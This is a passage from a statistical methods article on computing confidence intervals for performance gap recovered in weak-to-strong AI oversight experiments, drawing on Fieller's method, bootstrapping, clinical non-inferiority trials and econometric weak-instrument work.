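Some papers give error bars for the gain and the gap but not the covariance. For that case, von Luxburg and Franz prove that a cruder method is valid, which takes a confidence interval for each difference and finds the smallest and largest ratios that the two intervals allow. If each interval has 97.5% confidence, the interval for the ratio has at least 95%. The cruder method gives a wider interval, which runs from 0.04 to 1.66 in the wide-gap example.

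### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces formulas with repeated resampling. To apply it to PGR, a researcher would:

1. draw 1,000 questions at random from an arm's 1,000 test questions, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all;
2. do the same for the other arms, or use the same drawn questions in every arm if the models took the same test;
3. recompute W, S, C and PGR;
4. repeat this a few thousand times and sort the resulting ratios.

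The percentile method sorts the resampled ratios and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits of the 95% interval. It assumes that the resampled ratios vary around the measured ratio in much the same way as measured ratios vary around the true ratio.

The bias-corrected and accelerated method, or BCa, adjusts which percentiles to use. If noticeably more or fewer than half of the resampled ratios lie below the measured one, the list is off-centre. BCa converts that share into a normal z-value, z₀. It also estimates how quickly the standard error changes as the ratio changes, by leaving out one question at a time, and expresses this as a number γ. The lower limit is then the percentile

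$$\Phi\!\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 - 1.96}{1 - \gamma(z_0 - 1.96)}\right)$$

where Φ converts a z-value into a probability. With no correction (z₀ and γ both zero), this is the 2.5th percentile again. The upper limit uses +1.96.

For the wide gap, the percentile bootstrap gives about 0.13 to 0.84, the same as Fieller's method. When nearly every resampled gap is positive, a resampled PGR is below r exactly when the resampled D − rG is negative. Finding the r for which this happens 2.5% of the time therefore leads to the same quadratic equation as Fieller's method.

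The percentile and delta-method intervals no longer agree once resampled gaps can be negative. In the narrow-gap example, about 16% of them are, so the sorted list mixes ratios with opposite meanings. A few resamples have a gap of exactly zero, so their PGR is undefined, and a program that silently drops them removes the clearest sign of trouble. The percentile interval would be roughly −6.3 to 7.3, which is a better warning than the delta method's −1.2 to 2.2. However, it is still finite, and its limits would vary from one run of the program to the next because so few resamples fall in the far tails.

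*Fieller's Problems and Resampling Techniques* (Hwang, 1995) proposed computing the Fieller test statistic on each resample. This statistic is D − R̂G divided by its standard error, with R̂ held at the measured PGR. The distribution of the resampled values supplies the cut-off that replaces 1.96 in Fieller's quadratic. The interval can be unbounded, as Fieller's can, but its cut-off does not rely on the normal distribution. Franz reports that, for skewed data, the interval's coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for Fieller's method.

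Von Luxburg and Franz recommend using the same cut-off in both directions. With separate cut-offs for the two sides, about 20 of 1,000 simulated intervals were unbounded in one direction only. Such an interval wrongly implies that the data determine the sign of the denominator.

### Bayesian simulation

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the true accuracies before the test, and updates it with the results. The simplest prior treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If a model then answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, its true accuracy has a beta distribution with parameters 701 and 301, which is concentrated narrowly around 0.70. The researcher draws one accuracy for each arm from that arm's distribution, computes PGR, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the simulated values form the interval.

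With this much data and a flat prior, the limits are almost the same as those from the percentile bootstrap in both examples. The simulated PGR also has heavy tails, so a paper should give its median rather than its mean.

The draws contain more than the ratio, though. *Bayesian estimation of cost-effectiveness ratios from clinical trials* (1999) deals with a similar fraction from medicine, the extra cost of a treatment divided by its extra benefit. Instead of one interval, it computes the probability of each combination of signs for the two differences, and then separate intervals for the combinations of interest. Applied to the narrow-gap example, this gives:

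| | Gap above zero | Gap below zero |
|---|---|---|
| Student better than supervisor | 63% | 6% |
| Student worse than supervisor | 21% | 10% |

PGR is positive in 73% of the draws, but this includes the 10% in which both differences are negative, meaning the student did worse than its supervisor.

A Bayesian interval depends on its prior, most of all when the gap is small. A researcher might assume that the larger model has the higher ceiling and keep only the draws with a positive gap. This is often reasonable, but the student would still be worse than its supervisor in a quarter of the remaining draws, making PGR negative. A stronger prior that confines PGR to values between 0 and 1 always keeps the interval within that range, but on a task with hardly any gap, the interval would mostly reflect the prior. The 95% is a degree of belief that the interval contains the true value, given the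 prior and the data. Over repeated experiments, 95% of such intervals would not necessarily contain the true value for every possible true value.

### Why a valid interval must sometimes be unbounded

No method produces intervals that are always finite and contain the true ratio 95% of the time. Gleser and Hwang (1987) proved in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter* that, for a family of related problems, no interval can have both a finite average length and a guaranteed coverage above zero. Koschat (1987) proved in *A Characterization of the Fieller Solution* that no procedure that always gives bounded intervals can guarantee coverage for a ratio of two normal means. He also showed that within a large class of sensible procedures, Fieller's is the only one with exact coverage.

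*Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models* (Dufour, 1997) gave a more general version. To see the logic for PGR, suppose all three models have a true accuracy of 0.70, so there is no gap and PGR is undefined. If the ceiling were instead 0.70001 and the student 0.701, PGR would be 100, yet the test results would look practically the same. With a slightly different student, PGR could be 1,000 or −50, and again nobody could tell from the scores.

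A valid 95% method must include 100 in 95% of its intervals whenever the true PGR is 100, even if the three models differ only slightly. The data are then nearly identical to those from three equal models, so the method must also include 100 about 95% of the time when the models are equal. The same is true of 1,000, −50 and every other number. But if a method's intervals are always finite, the chance that they include a number must fall towards zero as that number grows. Such a method therefore has coverage far below 95% for some true values, and its worst-case coverage is zero whatever its nominal confidence level.

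Dufour shows that neither corrected standard errors nor bootstrapping can fix this problem if the intervals they produce are always finite. More data does not fix it either. Hwang and Liu (1992), in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*, note that for the models covered by the 1987 proof, the minimum coverage is zero at any fixed sample size, because the true denominator can always be smaller.

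Fieller's method meets the requirement by producing unbounded intervals as often as necessary. When the true gap is zero, 95% of its intervals are unbounded. In repetitions of the narrow-gap experiment, about 83% would be unbounded, compared with about one in 1,700 for the wide-gap experiment.

How badly the theorem affects ordinary intervals for PGR depends on how extreme the true value can be. If the supervisor scores 0.70, the ceiling 0.701 and the student 0.75, the true PGR is 50. With 1,000 questions per arm, the measured gap between supervisor and ceiling would typically be a couple of percentage points, positive or negative, and the measured PGR would be a single-digit number. Only about a quarter of delta-method intervals would contain 50.

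If the true PGR is between 0 and 1, the delta method's coverage is far better than the theorem might suggest. Suppose the three arms have independent errors with equal variance σ². Then V(r) is at least 1.5σ² for every r, and at most 2σ² for r between 0 and 1. The delta method can therefore understate the relevant variance by at most a quarter, and its coverage cannot fall below about 91%, however small the gap. Its intervals become extremely wide when the measured gap is close to zero, which Dufour's result for bounded quantities shows is unavoidable. Even if PGR is known to lie between 0 and 1, a valid 95% interval must span that entire range at least 90% of the time when there is no gap.

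The delta interval for the narrow gap, −1.2 to 2.2, covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Someone who is sure that the true PGR is in that range learns nothing from the interval, as with the Fieller interval, but is not misled. The delta interval misleads people who treat −1.2 and 2.2 as reliable limits on the PGR.

### How often do the intervals contain the true value?

Statisticians check interval methods by simulation. They choose the true values, generate artificial data many times, and count how often the interval contains the true ratio.

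Franz did this for 95% intervals with samples of 20 and 500 paired measurements, over a wide range of error sizes in the numerator and denominator. Fieller's intervals and Hwang's bootstrap intervals contained the true ratio close to 95% of the time in every case. The delta method and the BCa bootstrap were accurate where the denominator was typically significantly different from zero, and failed where it was not. Percentile intervals behaved much like BCa intervals. With fewer than about 15 measurements, all the bootstrap intervals contained the true ratio slightly too rarely, which is a concern for anyone who resamples a handful of training runs.

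Franz also tested a shortcut that treats the denominator as exactly known and divides the numerator's standard error by it. The shortcut could give very inaccurate intervals even when the denominator was well measured, if the denominator's relative error was larger than the numerator's.

von Luxburg and Franz ran 1,000 repetitions for each setting, with samples of 20, 100 and 1,000 and a target of 90%. With normal data, Fieller's coverage was very close to the target and tended to err slightly on the high side, while Hwang's bootstrap tended to err slightly on the low side. Skewed data made little difference, even with samples of 20. The exception was data with such heavy tails that the variance is infinite, where the coverage of both methods fell below 20%. The calculation from two separate intervals, combined with a bootstrap suited to heavy tails, never dropped below 70%. Test accuracies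 are safe from this problem because every answer scores 0 or 1. It could matter for an open-ended measure such as profit or running time.

Health economists have compared the same methods because their cost-effectiveness ratio also has a noisy difference in the denominator. *Confidence Intervals for Cost–Effectiveness Ratios* (Polsky, Glick and colleagues, 1997) simulated trials in which a treatment cut mortality from 25% to 15% or from 55% to 45%, with correlations between costs and effects ranging from −0.5 to 0.5. Fieller's method and the bootstrap were more consistently accurate than the delta method, whose upper limits were too low.

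The delta method can be wrong in the same way for PGR when a technique works well. If the student in the wide-gap example had scored 0.79, its PGR would be 0.9. The delta interval would be 0.56 to 1.24 and the Fieller interval 0.59 to 1.32.

Geneticists have found a similar pattern. In simulations with samples of 500, *A statistical measure for the skewness of X chromosome inactivation* found that the delta method generally had the worst coverage and that its intervals mostly missed the true value on the same side. Fieller's intervals missed more evenly on both sides, although in some settings they contained the true value more often than intended. *A review of instrumental variable estimators for Mendelian randomization*, which covers methods that use genetic variants to study cause and effect, notes that Fieller's intervals may be preferable when the variant has only a weak effect on the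 supposed cause. That effect is the denominator of the ratio, so a weak effect corresponds to a small performance gap.

None of these simulations used PGR itself, and most did not have a score that appears in both the numerator and the denominator, as the weak score does in PGR. But Franz repeated his simulations with correlations from −0.99 to 0.99 between numerator and denominator, and the results hardly changed. The evidence favours Fieller's method as the default for PGR. It requires only the scores and their variances and covariances, and involves solving one quadratic equation.

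### Is an unbounded interval any use?

One objection is that an interval containing every number is uninformative, and a researcher who has trained three models and run three tests wants a result to report. It is also strange to attach "95% confidence" to the whole number line, which is certain to contain the true value.

The second complaint is partly about wording. The 95% is the method's success rate over many experiments, and the unbounded intervals count as successes. Franz mentions a proposal to state the confidence as 100% when the interval is the whole number line and as 95% otherwise.

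An unbounded interval is uninformative because the experiment did not measure the gap precisely enough to divide by it. Franz calls this a discomforting result but a simple consequence of choosing to study a ratio. *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events* makes the same point about medical trials, where the ratio is ill-defined when the true difference in benefit is at or near zero, and an unbounded interval reflects that. A finite interval from another method would contain no extra information about the models.

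The scores are still informative when the interval for the ratio is unbounded. In the narrow-gap example, the 95% interval is −3 to 5 points for the student's gain and −2 to 6 points for the gap. These intervals show that the supervisor and the ceiling are close together and that any benefit from the technique is small in absolute terms. Researchers can also test, without computing the ratio, whether the student recovered at least a chosen fraction of the gap. If the true gap is 2 points, they would need about 8,000 questions per arm to have an 80% chance of a bounded interval for the ratio.

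Researchers should not report PGR only for the tasks where the Fieller interval is bounded. Tsao (1998) studied this practice for problems of this type and found it unjustifiable. Among the bounded intervals, the minimum coverage is zero, even though the full procedure is valid.

This selection is a practical danger for PGR because the gap and the student's gain are both measured from the same weak score. If a technique does nothing on many tasks with almost no true gap, its true PGR is 0, but the supervisor will sometimes score well below its true accuracy by chance. That low score can make the gap look significant, so that the interval is bounded, and also make the student's gain look significant. If the three arms have equal errors and a paper leaves out the tasks with unbounded intervals, about 18% of the remaining intervals will exclude zero and make the useless technique appear to work,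 compared with the 5% a reader would expect.

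## Which claims can be tested without dividing by the gap?

Researchers can test most claims about a supervision technique directly on the scores, without computing a ratio. They need the ratio only to report the recovered fraction or compare it between tasks.

| Claim | Quantity to test | Must the gap be positive? |
|---|---|---|
| The student beats its supervisor | S − W | No |
| Method A's student beats method B's (same task and models) | S_A − S_B | No |
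| The student recovers at least a fraction t of the gap | S − tC − (1 − t)W | Yes |
| The student recovers, say, 60% of the gap | (S − W)/(C − W) | Yes |
| The recovered fraction is larger on one task than on another | Two ratios | Yes, on both tasks |

The tests below use a one-sided significance level of 2.5%, which matches the 95% intervals used so far. An estimate passes if it is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero.

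### Comparing a student with its supervisor or another student

To show that a student beats its supervisor, researchers need only the gain, S − W. In the wide-gap example, the gain is 5 points with a standard error of 2.0, so it passes the test at 2.5 standard errors above zero. In the narrow-gap example, the gain is 1 point, or only half a standard error. Because this test doesn't use the ceiling, Khan and colleagues could measure how much debate helped human judges without a human expert condition.

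When two methods use the same task and models, W and C are the same for both:

$$\frac{S_A-W}{C-W}-\frac{S_B-W}{C-W}=\frac{S_A-S_B}{C-W}$$

As long as the gap is positive, one method recovers more of it than another exactly when its student scores higher. Suppose two methods on the wide-gap task produce students that score 0.79 and 0.73. Their PGRs are 0.9 and 0.3, with delta intervals of 0.56 to 1.24 and −0.05 to 0.65. The experiment can separate the methods even though these intervals overlap, because the student scores differ by 6 points, or 3.1 standard errors. The overlap is misleading partly because the intervals include the errors in W and C, which cannot change the order of the two methods.

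This shortcut fails if a method also changes the ceiling, as extra training on chatbot conversations did in Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling experiments. A researcher who picks the best of many methods also needs to correct for the number tried.

### "At least half of the gap"

Often a researcher wants to show that a technique recovers a worthwhile share of the gap, and the exact share matters less. If the gap is positive, PGR is above t exactly when

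$$S - tC - (1-t)W > 0$$

Fieller's method uses this same quantity, but here t is fixed at a single value. The quantity's standard error is the square root of V(t) from the previous section. Setting t to 0 tests whether the student beats its supervisor, and setting t to 1 tests whether the student beats the ceiling.

In the wide-gap example, the measured PGR is 0.5, but the data support only a modest claim. The claim that the student recovered at least 10% of the gap passes at 2.1 standard errors, but the claim that it recovered at least 25% fails at 1.4. If the student had scored 0.79, the claim that it recovered at least half the gap would pass at 2.5.

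Researchers should claim that a student recovers a minimum fraction of the gap only if C − W is also significantly above zero. If the ceiling and the supervisor are equally accurate, the expression reduces to S − W for every t, so any student that clearly beats its supervisor would pass the test for "at least 90% of the gap" on a task with no gap. Running both tests requires no correction for multiple comparisons, because if the combined claim is false, at least one of its parts is false, and the test of that part passes at most 2.5% of the time.

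### The same test in drug trials

The same problem arises in three-arm non-inferiority trials, which compare a new drug with an established reference drug and a placebo. The aim is to show that the new drug keeps at least a chosen share of the reference drug's advantage over placebo. The share it keeps is PGR, with the placebo as the weak arm, the new drug as the student and the reference drug as the ceiling. Mielke and Munk (2009), in *The assessment and planning of non-inferiority trials for retention of effect hypotheses*, test this claim with the same expression, without dividing by the gap.

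Choosing t, the threshold for PGR, is a judgement that researchers should make before they see the scores. Clinical trials require a similar judgement. *Non-inferiority trials*, a guide for clinicians, reports that many experts let a new treatment lose at most 50%, and preferably at most 20%, of the standard treatment's effect on serious outcomes, which corresponds to a t of 0.5 or 0.8. The guide adds that no validated rule exists.

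The placebo arm is there because an established drug sometimes fails to work in a particular trial. *The Escitalopram versus Electric Current Therapy for Treating Depression Clinical Study (ELECT-TDCS)*, a plan for a three-arm trial, notes that up to half of antidepressant trials fail to show that the active drug beats placebo. When the reference drug has no effect, showing that a new drug is non-inferior to it is "both easy and worthless" (Scharpenberg and Brannath, 2022, *Simultaneous confidence intervals for an extended Koch-Röhmel design*).

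Statisticians disagree about which test should come first. Pigeot and colleagues (2003) first test whether the reference drug beats placebo, and only then test the retained share. Koch and Röhmel (2004) first test whether the new drug beats placebo, because they do not want to blame a new drug for the reference drug's failure.

Mielke and Munk reanalyse a trial in which 29.5% of patients on placebo had recovered from depression after eight weeks, compared with 36.9% on the reference drug paroxetine and 50.0% on the new drug duloxetine. Duloxetine passes the test for retaining at least 80% of paroxetine's effect, at 2.1 standard errors, but paroxetine beat placebo by only about one standard error. The analysis would stop there under the order of Pigeot and colleagues, but continue under Koch and Röhmel's because duloxetine beat placebo by 2.8 standard errors. The measured share of paroxetine's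 effect is 2.8, and its 95% Fieller set consists of all values above 0.88 or below −1.7. The trial is good evidence that duloxetine works, but it supports the claim of "at least 80% of paroxetine's effect" only for someone who already believes that paroxetine works.

Koch and Röhmel's order makes sense if the main question is whether the new drug works, as it may be for a doctor. But a PGR claim is about the gap, so the gap has to be tested before the fraction. A reasonable sequence is to test S − W, then C − W, then the minimum fraction, stopping at the first failure. Each test can use the full 2.5% level, because a false claim is possible only if the first untrue statement in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 2.5%.

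Scharpenberg and Brannath also describe a fallback for trials in which the reference drug performs poorly. The new drug must then beat placebo by a set fraction of the reference drug's effect in earlier trials. In an oversight experiment, if earlier work had measured a 10-point gap, researchers could require a student to beat its supervisor by half that gap, or 5 points. This assumes that the old gap still applies. Mielke and Munk call that kind of projection the most problematic part of designs that rely on historical effects. A different prompt or training setup could easily change a gap between language models.

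All of these tests treat the scores as approximately normal, which works well for a test of 1,000 questions but less well for a few dozen human judgements. *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials* (2014) simulated trials with success-or-failure outcomes and 30 or 60 patients in total across the three arms. At a nominal error rate of 5%, the plain version of the test had a median error rate of about 6.5%. Estimating the variance under the assumption that the retained share is exactly t brought the median to 5.0%, and adding a bootstrap made the error rate more consistent from case to case.

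### Dividing a budget of training runs

Test questions rarely need dividing between the arms, since every model can answer all of them. Training runs do. Suppose the score of a single run has the same variance σ² in each arm, and the arms have n_S, n_C and n_W runs. The expression for "at least t" then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_S}+\frac{t^2}{n_C}+\frac{(1-t)^2}{n_W}\right)$$

One extra student run reduces this by about σ²/n_S². An extra ceiling run reduces it by about t²σ²/n_C², and an extra weak run by about (1 − t)²σ²/n_W². At the best allocation these reductions are equal, because otherwise moving a run from one arm to another would help. Setting them equal and taking square roots gives

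$$n_S : n_C : n_W = 1 : t : (1-t)$$

The student arm gets half of the runs for any threshold t. With 24 runs, a test of "at least half" should use 12 student, 6 ceiling and 6 weak runs, and a test of "at least three quarters" should use 12, 9 and 3. Splitting the runs equally among the three arms would take about 27 runs to match the precision of the first design and about 29 to match the second.

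Mielke and Munk derive a more general rule in which each arm's share is also proportional to its standard deviation. As a rule of thumb, they recommend splitting patients between new drug, reference and placebo in the ratio 1 : t : (1 − t) instead of the usual 2 : 2 : 1. They report that the best allocation can cut a trial's size by 20% or more.

When t is close to 1, the rule leaves hardly any runs for the weak arm. With 12, 9 and 3 runs, the standard error of the gap is 0.67σ, compared with 0.5σ for an equal split, so the researchers may fail to show that there is a gap. *Confidence limits for the averted infections ratio* describes the same paradox in trials of infection prevention. When the two active treatments are equally good, the size of the placebo group does not seem to matter, yet the group must be large enough for a stable estimate.

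Weak models take little compute to run, and when runs differ in compute, the same argument applies with each arm's share divided by the square root of the compute per run. If a weak run uses a hundredth of the compute of a strong one, the best ratio of student to ceiling to weak runs is 1 : t : 10(1 − t). For "at least three quarters", that means 12 student, 9 ceiling and 30 weak runs. The 27 additional weak runs together use about a quarter of the compute of one strong run and reduce the standard error of the gap from 0.67σ to 0.38σ.

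Oversight experiments often test several methods against one supervisor and one ceiling. *Extension of three-arm non-inferiority studies to trials with multiple new treatments* covers the equivalent medical trials, which test several new drugs together. If every run takes the same compute and there are m methods, the ratio of runs in each shared arm (supervisor or ceiling) to runs in each student arm should be √m times what it would be with one method. With four methods and t = 0.5, every arm gets the same number of runs. These calculations assume that runs are independent, which is not true of students that learn from the same supervisor's labels.

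### How large should the gap be? A rule from medicine

Medical researchers met the small-denominator problem again when they looked for surrogate endpoints, quick measurements that can stand in for an outcome that takes years to appear. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed estimating the proportion of a treatment's effect that the surrogate explains. They compare the effect before and after adjusting for the surrogate:

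$$\text{proportion explained} = 1-\frac{\text{adjusted effect}}{\text{unadjusted effect}}$$

PGR has the same form, since it equals 1 − (C − S)/(C − W). The gap, C − W, corresponds to the unadjusted effect, and the student's shortfall, C − S, corresponds to the effect that remains after adjustment.

Freedman and colleagues give the example of a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug in 3,806 men. The drug reduced heart disease, with an effect 2.1 standard errors from zero. Adjusting for cholesterol halved the effect, so cholesterol seemed to explain 50% of the benefit, but the 95% Fieller interval ran from 7% to 591%, which they considered too wide to be useful. The change in the estimated effect, not divided by the original effect, was more informative. It was 2.3 standard errors from zero, so cholesterol explained at least part of the benefit.

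They concluded that a reasonably precise estimate requires an unadjusted effect at least four times its standard error. This advice is sometimes too lenient for PGR. The table gives their calculated chances of showing that a surrogate explains at least half, or at least three quarters, of an effect when it truly explains all of it, which depend on the correlation between the two estimated effects.

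| Unadjusted effect, in standard errors | At least 1/2, correlation 0.9 | At least 1/2, correlation 0.5 | At least 3/4, correlation 0.9 | At least 3/4, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 21% | 9% | 8% |
| 4 | 92% | 64% | 25% | 20% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 93% | 48% | 38% |
| 8 | 100% | 99.6% | 73% | 60% |

A gap of four standard errors is enough to test a claim of "at least half" when the correlation is about 0.9, roughly its value in the cholesterol trial. For PGR with three independent and equally noisy arms, the correlation between C − S and C − W is 0.5, because they share only the ceiling. A student that truly matches the ceiling would then have a 64% chance of passing at a gap z-score of 4. If its true PGR is 0.8, the chance is 28%, and an 80% chance of passing requires a gap z-score of about 8.

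In later simulations, Freedman (2001), in *Confidence intervals and statistical power of the 'Validation' ratio*, found that Fieller's method had better coverage and power than the delta method. He expected the ratio to be of limited use in clinical trials because their treatment effects are often small. Bebu, Mathew and Agan, in *Inference for Surrogate Endpoint Validation in the Binary Case*, found that both methods had poor coverage for binary outcomes.

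*The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) lists very wide intervals and values outside 0 to 1 as problems with the proportion explained. In its example, the estimate is 0.65, with an interval of −0.22 to 1.51. The treatment effect is 1.8 standard errors from zero, so a 95% Fieller interval would be unbounded. The correlation between surrogate and outcome within treatment groups, which does not require dividing by the treatment effect, is 0.75, with an interval of 0.69 to 0.82.

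### Weak instruments in economics

Economists have argued for decades over a cut-off for the denominator. They often want to know how X affects Y when something unmeasured may affect both. One solution is to find an instrument, a third variable that affects Y only through X. For instance, a study of how skilled migrants affected the Prussian economy used population losses from plague as an instrument for where Huguenot refugees settled. With a single instrument, the estimate is the instrument's effect on Y divided by its effect on X. An instrument with little effect on X is called weak. In *Weak Instruments in IV Regression*, Andrews, Stock and Sun (2019) trace the problems that weak instruments cause to the behaviour of ratios that Fieller studied.

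Researchers usually report the strength of a single instrument as an F-statistic, which is the square of the denominator's z-score. A common rule is to trust ordinary intervals, the equivalent of delta intervals, when F is above 10, which corresponds to a gap z-score of 3.2. Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2021), in *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV*, show that this rule does not guarantee 95% coverage. Guaranteeing it with the usual multiplier of 1.96 requires an F above 104.7, or a z-score of 10.2. Lee and colleagues calculated in an earlier version of the paper that keeping the cut-off of 10 requires a multiplier of 3.43.

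In the final version, published in 2022, Lee and colleagues recommend a correction that varies smoothly with F instead of a single cut-off. It multiplies the standard error by 9.5 when F is 4 and by about 1.75 when F is 10, and leaves it unchanged when F reaches 104.7. About a quarter of the published results that had looked significant and had an F above 10 were no longer significant after the correction.

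PGR does not normally need a threshold as high as 104.7, which protects against the worst possible correlation between the errors in the numerator and denominator. The relevant correlation is between the errors in D − RG and G, where D is the student's gain, R the true PGR and G the gap. If the arms are independent and equally noisy and the true PGR is between 0 and 1, this correlation lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Lee and colleagues found that the ordinary test wrongly rejects the true value less than 5% of the time at correlations of 0 and 0.5. The rate can reach 13% at a correlation of 0.8, but a correlation that strong would require a true PGR of about 1.7 or −0.7.

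A cut-off is also unnecessary because economists have their own version of Fieller's method, the Anderson–Rubin test of 1949. It checks each candidate ratio using the undivided estimates, and its 95% interval is bounded if and only if F is above 3.84, the square of 1.96. Andrews and colleagues recommend the test for single instruments whatever the value of F, and warn that the bootstrap does not generally solve the problem. Yet Lee and colleagues found the Anderson–Rubin test in fewer than 3% of the published analyses they examined.

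Anderson–Rubin intervals can be extremely long when F is just above 3.84, and Lee and colleagues prove that even the bounded ones have infinite average length. The corrected intervals that Lee and colleagues propose have finite average length in those cases. In practice, however, Anderson–Rubin intervals seem to be shorter. *An Empirical Comparison of Weak-IV-Robust Procedures in Just-Identified Models* (Li, 2025) compares the two methods on published economics results, and the Anderson–Rubin interval was shorter in 97% of 127 cases. It is also shorter in the wide-gap example, where F is 27. The correction factor of 1.23 widens the delta interval from 0.17 to 0.83 to 0.10 to 0.90, while Fieller's method gives 0.13 to 0.84.

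### Planning a study

Testing undivided scores keeps the error rate under control, but it cannot replace missing data. If the true PGR is R, the expression for "at least t" has a true value of (R − t)G, which shrinks with the gap. The sample-size formula of Mielke and Munk, applied to n questions per arm with an 80% chance of success, becomes

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,v}{(R-t)^2\,G^2}$$

where v is the variance the expression would have with one question per arm. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions.

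The table assumes that the supervisor scores 0.70, the true PGR is 0.8, and the errors from the choice of test questions are independent. The second column gives the number of questions needed for a gap z-score of 5.2, the same as in the wide-gap example.

| True gap | Gap z-score of 5.2 | 80% chance of showing that the student beats its supervisor | 80% chance of showing "at least half" |
|---|---|---|---|
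| 2 points | 27,800 | 12,700 | 66,800 |
| 5 points | 4,300 | 2,000 | 10,200 |
| 10 points | 1,000 | 470 | 2,300 |
| 20 points | 200 | 100 | 430 |

With a 2-point gap, testing even the simplest claim takes more than 10,000 questions, while Burns and colleagues tested on 5,000 chess puzzles. Matching the wide-gap example takes about 28,000 questions, while one of Hase and colleagues' datasets had only 603 hard questions. Having all the models answer the same questions usually reduces the number needed, but variation between training runs adds noise that extra questions cannot remove.

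The alternative is to widen the gap by choosing a weaker supervisor or a stronger student. Widening it from 2 points to 10 reduces the number of questions needed by a factor of nearly 30. But PGR depends on which models researchers pair, so they would no longer be measuring the PGR of the original pair. In the 2023 chess experiments, PGR was much higher for closely matched pairs, so even a precise measurement on a wide pair would have been too low for a close one.

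The choice of supervisor and student can change which method looks better. For example, Burns and colleagues' confidence loss greatly helped the pairs with the widest gaps but slightly hurt small students. A team that tested only the widest gaps might have recommended the loss for small students too.

Model pairs with a wide gap make sense for claims about people supervising systems far more capable than themselves. If the plan is for each model to supervise a slightly better successor, the narrow gap matters, and researchers need either a very large test or a less ambitious claim. With 13,000 questions and a 2-point gap, they could probably show that a student with a true PGR of 0.8 beats its supervisor, but would have only about a one-in-four chance of showing that it recovers at least half of the gap.

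## Which random variation should the interval include?

An interval for PGR should include all the random variation that would arise if another team repeated the experiment to check the claim. If the claim is about one particular student model, the other team would test that same model on new questions, so the interval needs to include only the variation from the choice of questions. Most oversight papers make a broader claim, that a training method recovers some share of the gap. To check that, the other team would train a new supervisor, student and ceiling model, and each would perform slightly better or worse than the original.

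| Source of variation | Arms it affects | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | All three | More questions |
| Division of the data | All three | More splits, up to a limit |
| Supervisor's seed | Weak and student | More supervisors |
| Student's seed | Student | More students |
| Ceiling model's seed | Ceiling | More ceiling runs |
| Sampled answers, debates and judges | Any arm that uses them | More samples, more judges |

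The table leaves out pretraining, the expensive stage that produces the base models. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained the language model BERT 25 times with different seeds. Accuracy on a pronoun test hardly varied between the copies, but a correlation that measures gender bias ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Nobody is likely to pretrain a frontier model 25 times for an oversight experiment, so in practice a PGR and its interval apply only to the particular pretrained models used.

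### Test questions that all the models share

The three arms usually answer the same questions, although the examples so far treated them as if each had its own test. If the shared test happens to contain many easy questions, all three scores rise, and most of the rise cancels when one score is subtracted from another. A paired comparison uses this by taking the difference on each question before averaging.

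In the narrow-gap example, the supervisor scores 0.70 and the ceiling 0.72 on 1,000 questions. Suppose they disagree on 100 of them, with only the ceiling model right on 60 and only the supervisor right on 40. The difference is 1, −1 or 0 on each question, with variance 0.10 − 0.02², so

$$\text{SE}(G) = \sqrt{\frac{0.10 - 0.02^2}{1000}} = 0.010$$

With separate tests it was 0.020. The gap z-score doubles from 1.0 to 2.0 without a single extra question.

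The same trick works for the whole ratio. Let s, c and w be 1 or 0 according to whether the student, ceiling and weak models get question i right, and compute

$$u_i = s_i - r\,c_i - (1-r)\,w_i$$

for each candidate ratio r. The variance of these values divided by the number of questions is the V(r) that Fieller's method needs, with all the covariances between arms already in it. If every pair of models disagrees on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the narrow-gap PGR falls from 0.88 to 0.43. The Fieller interval shrinks from the whole number line to about −3.6 to 4.6, which is still useless, though now at least bounded.

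A disagreement rate of 10% may be optimistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's score at accuracy p. At 70% accuracy, that corresponds to disagreement on about 21% of questions and a standard error of 0.0145 for the gap. Wang expects pairing to reduce variance more when the models are similar. This may apply to a student and its ceiling, which start from the same pretrained model, but not to comparisons with the supervisor.

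Pairing assumes that the questions themselves are independent of one another, and often they are not. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may miss them all. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which add up the errors within each passage before squaring them:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\text{clusters}}\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{cluster}} (u_i - \bar u)\Big)^2$$

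On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error of a model's score was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the factor was only 1.10, so researchers have to compute it for each dataset. Burns and colleagues kept related items together when they divided their data, and the standard error should use the same grouping. Rewordings of one question should also be grouped. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions along with all their paraphrases.

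The normal approximation also gets worse on small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that, with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Clustered standard errors did not solve this when there was little data. In the extreme case, a ceiling model gets all 30 questions on a test right, and the usual formula gives it a standard error of zero, as if its true accuracy were certainly 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from 89% to 100%. For PGR, the Bayesian simulation described earlier avoids the zero standard error, but the version with a separate beta distribution for each arm ignores the pairing.

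### Sampled answers and sampled judges

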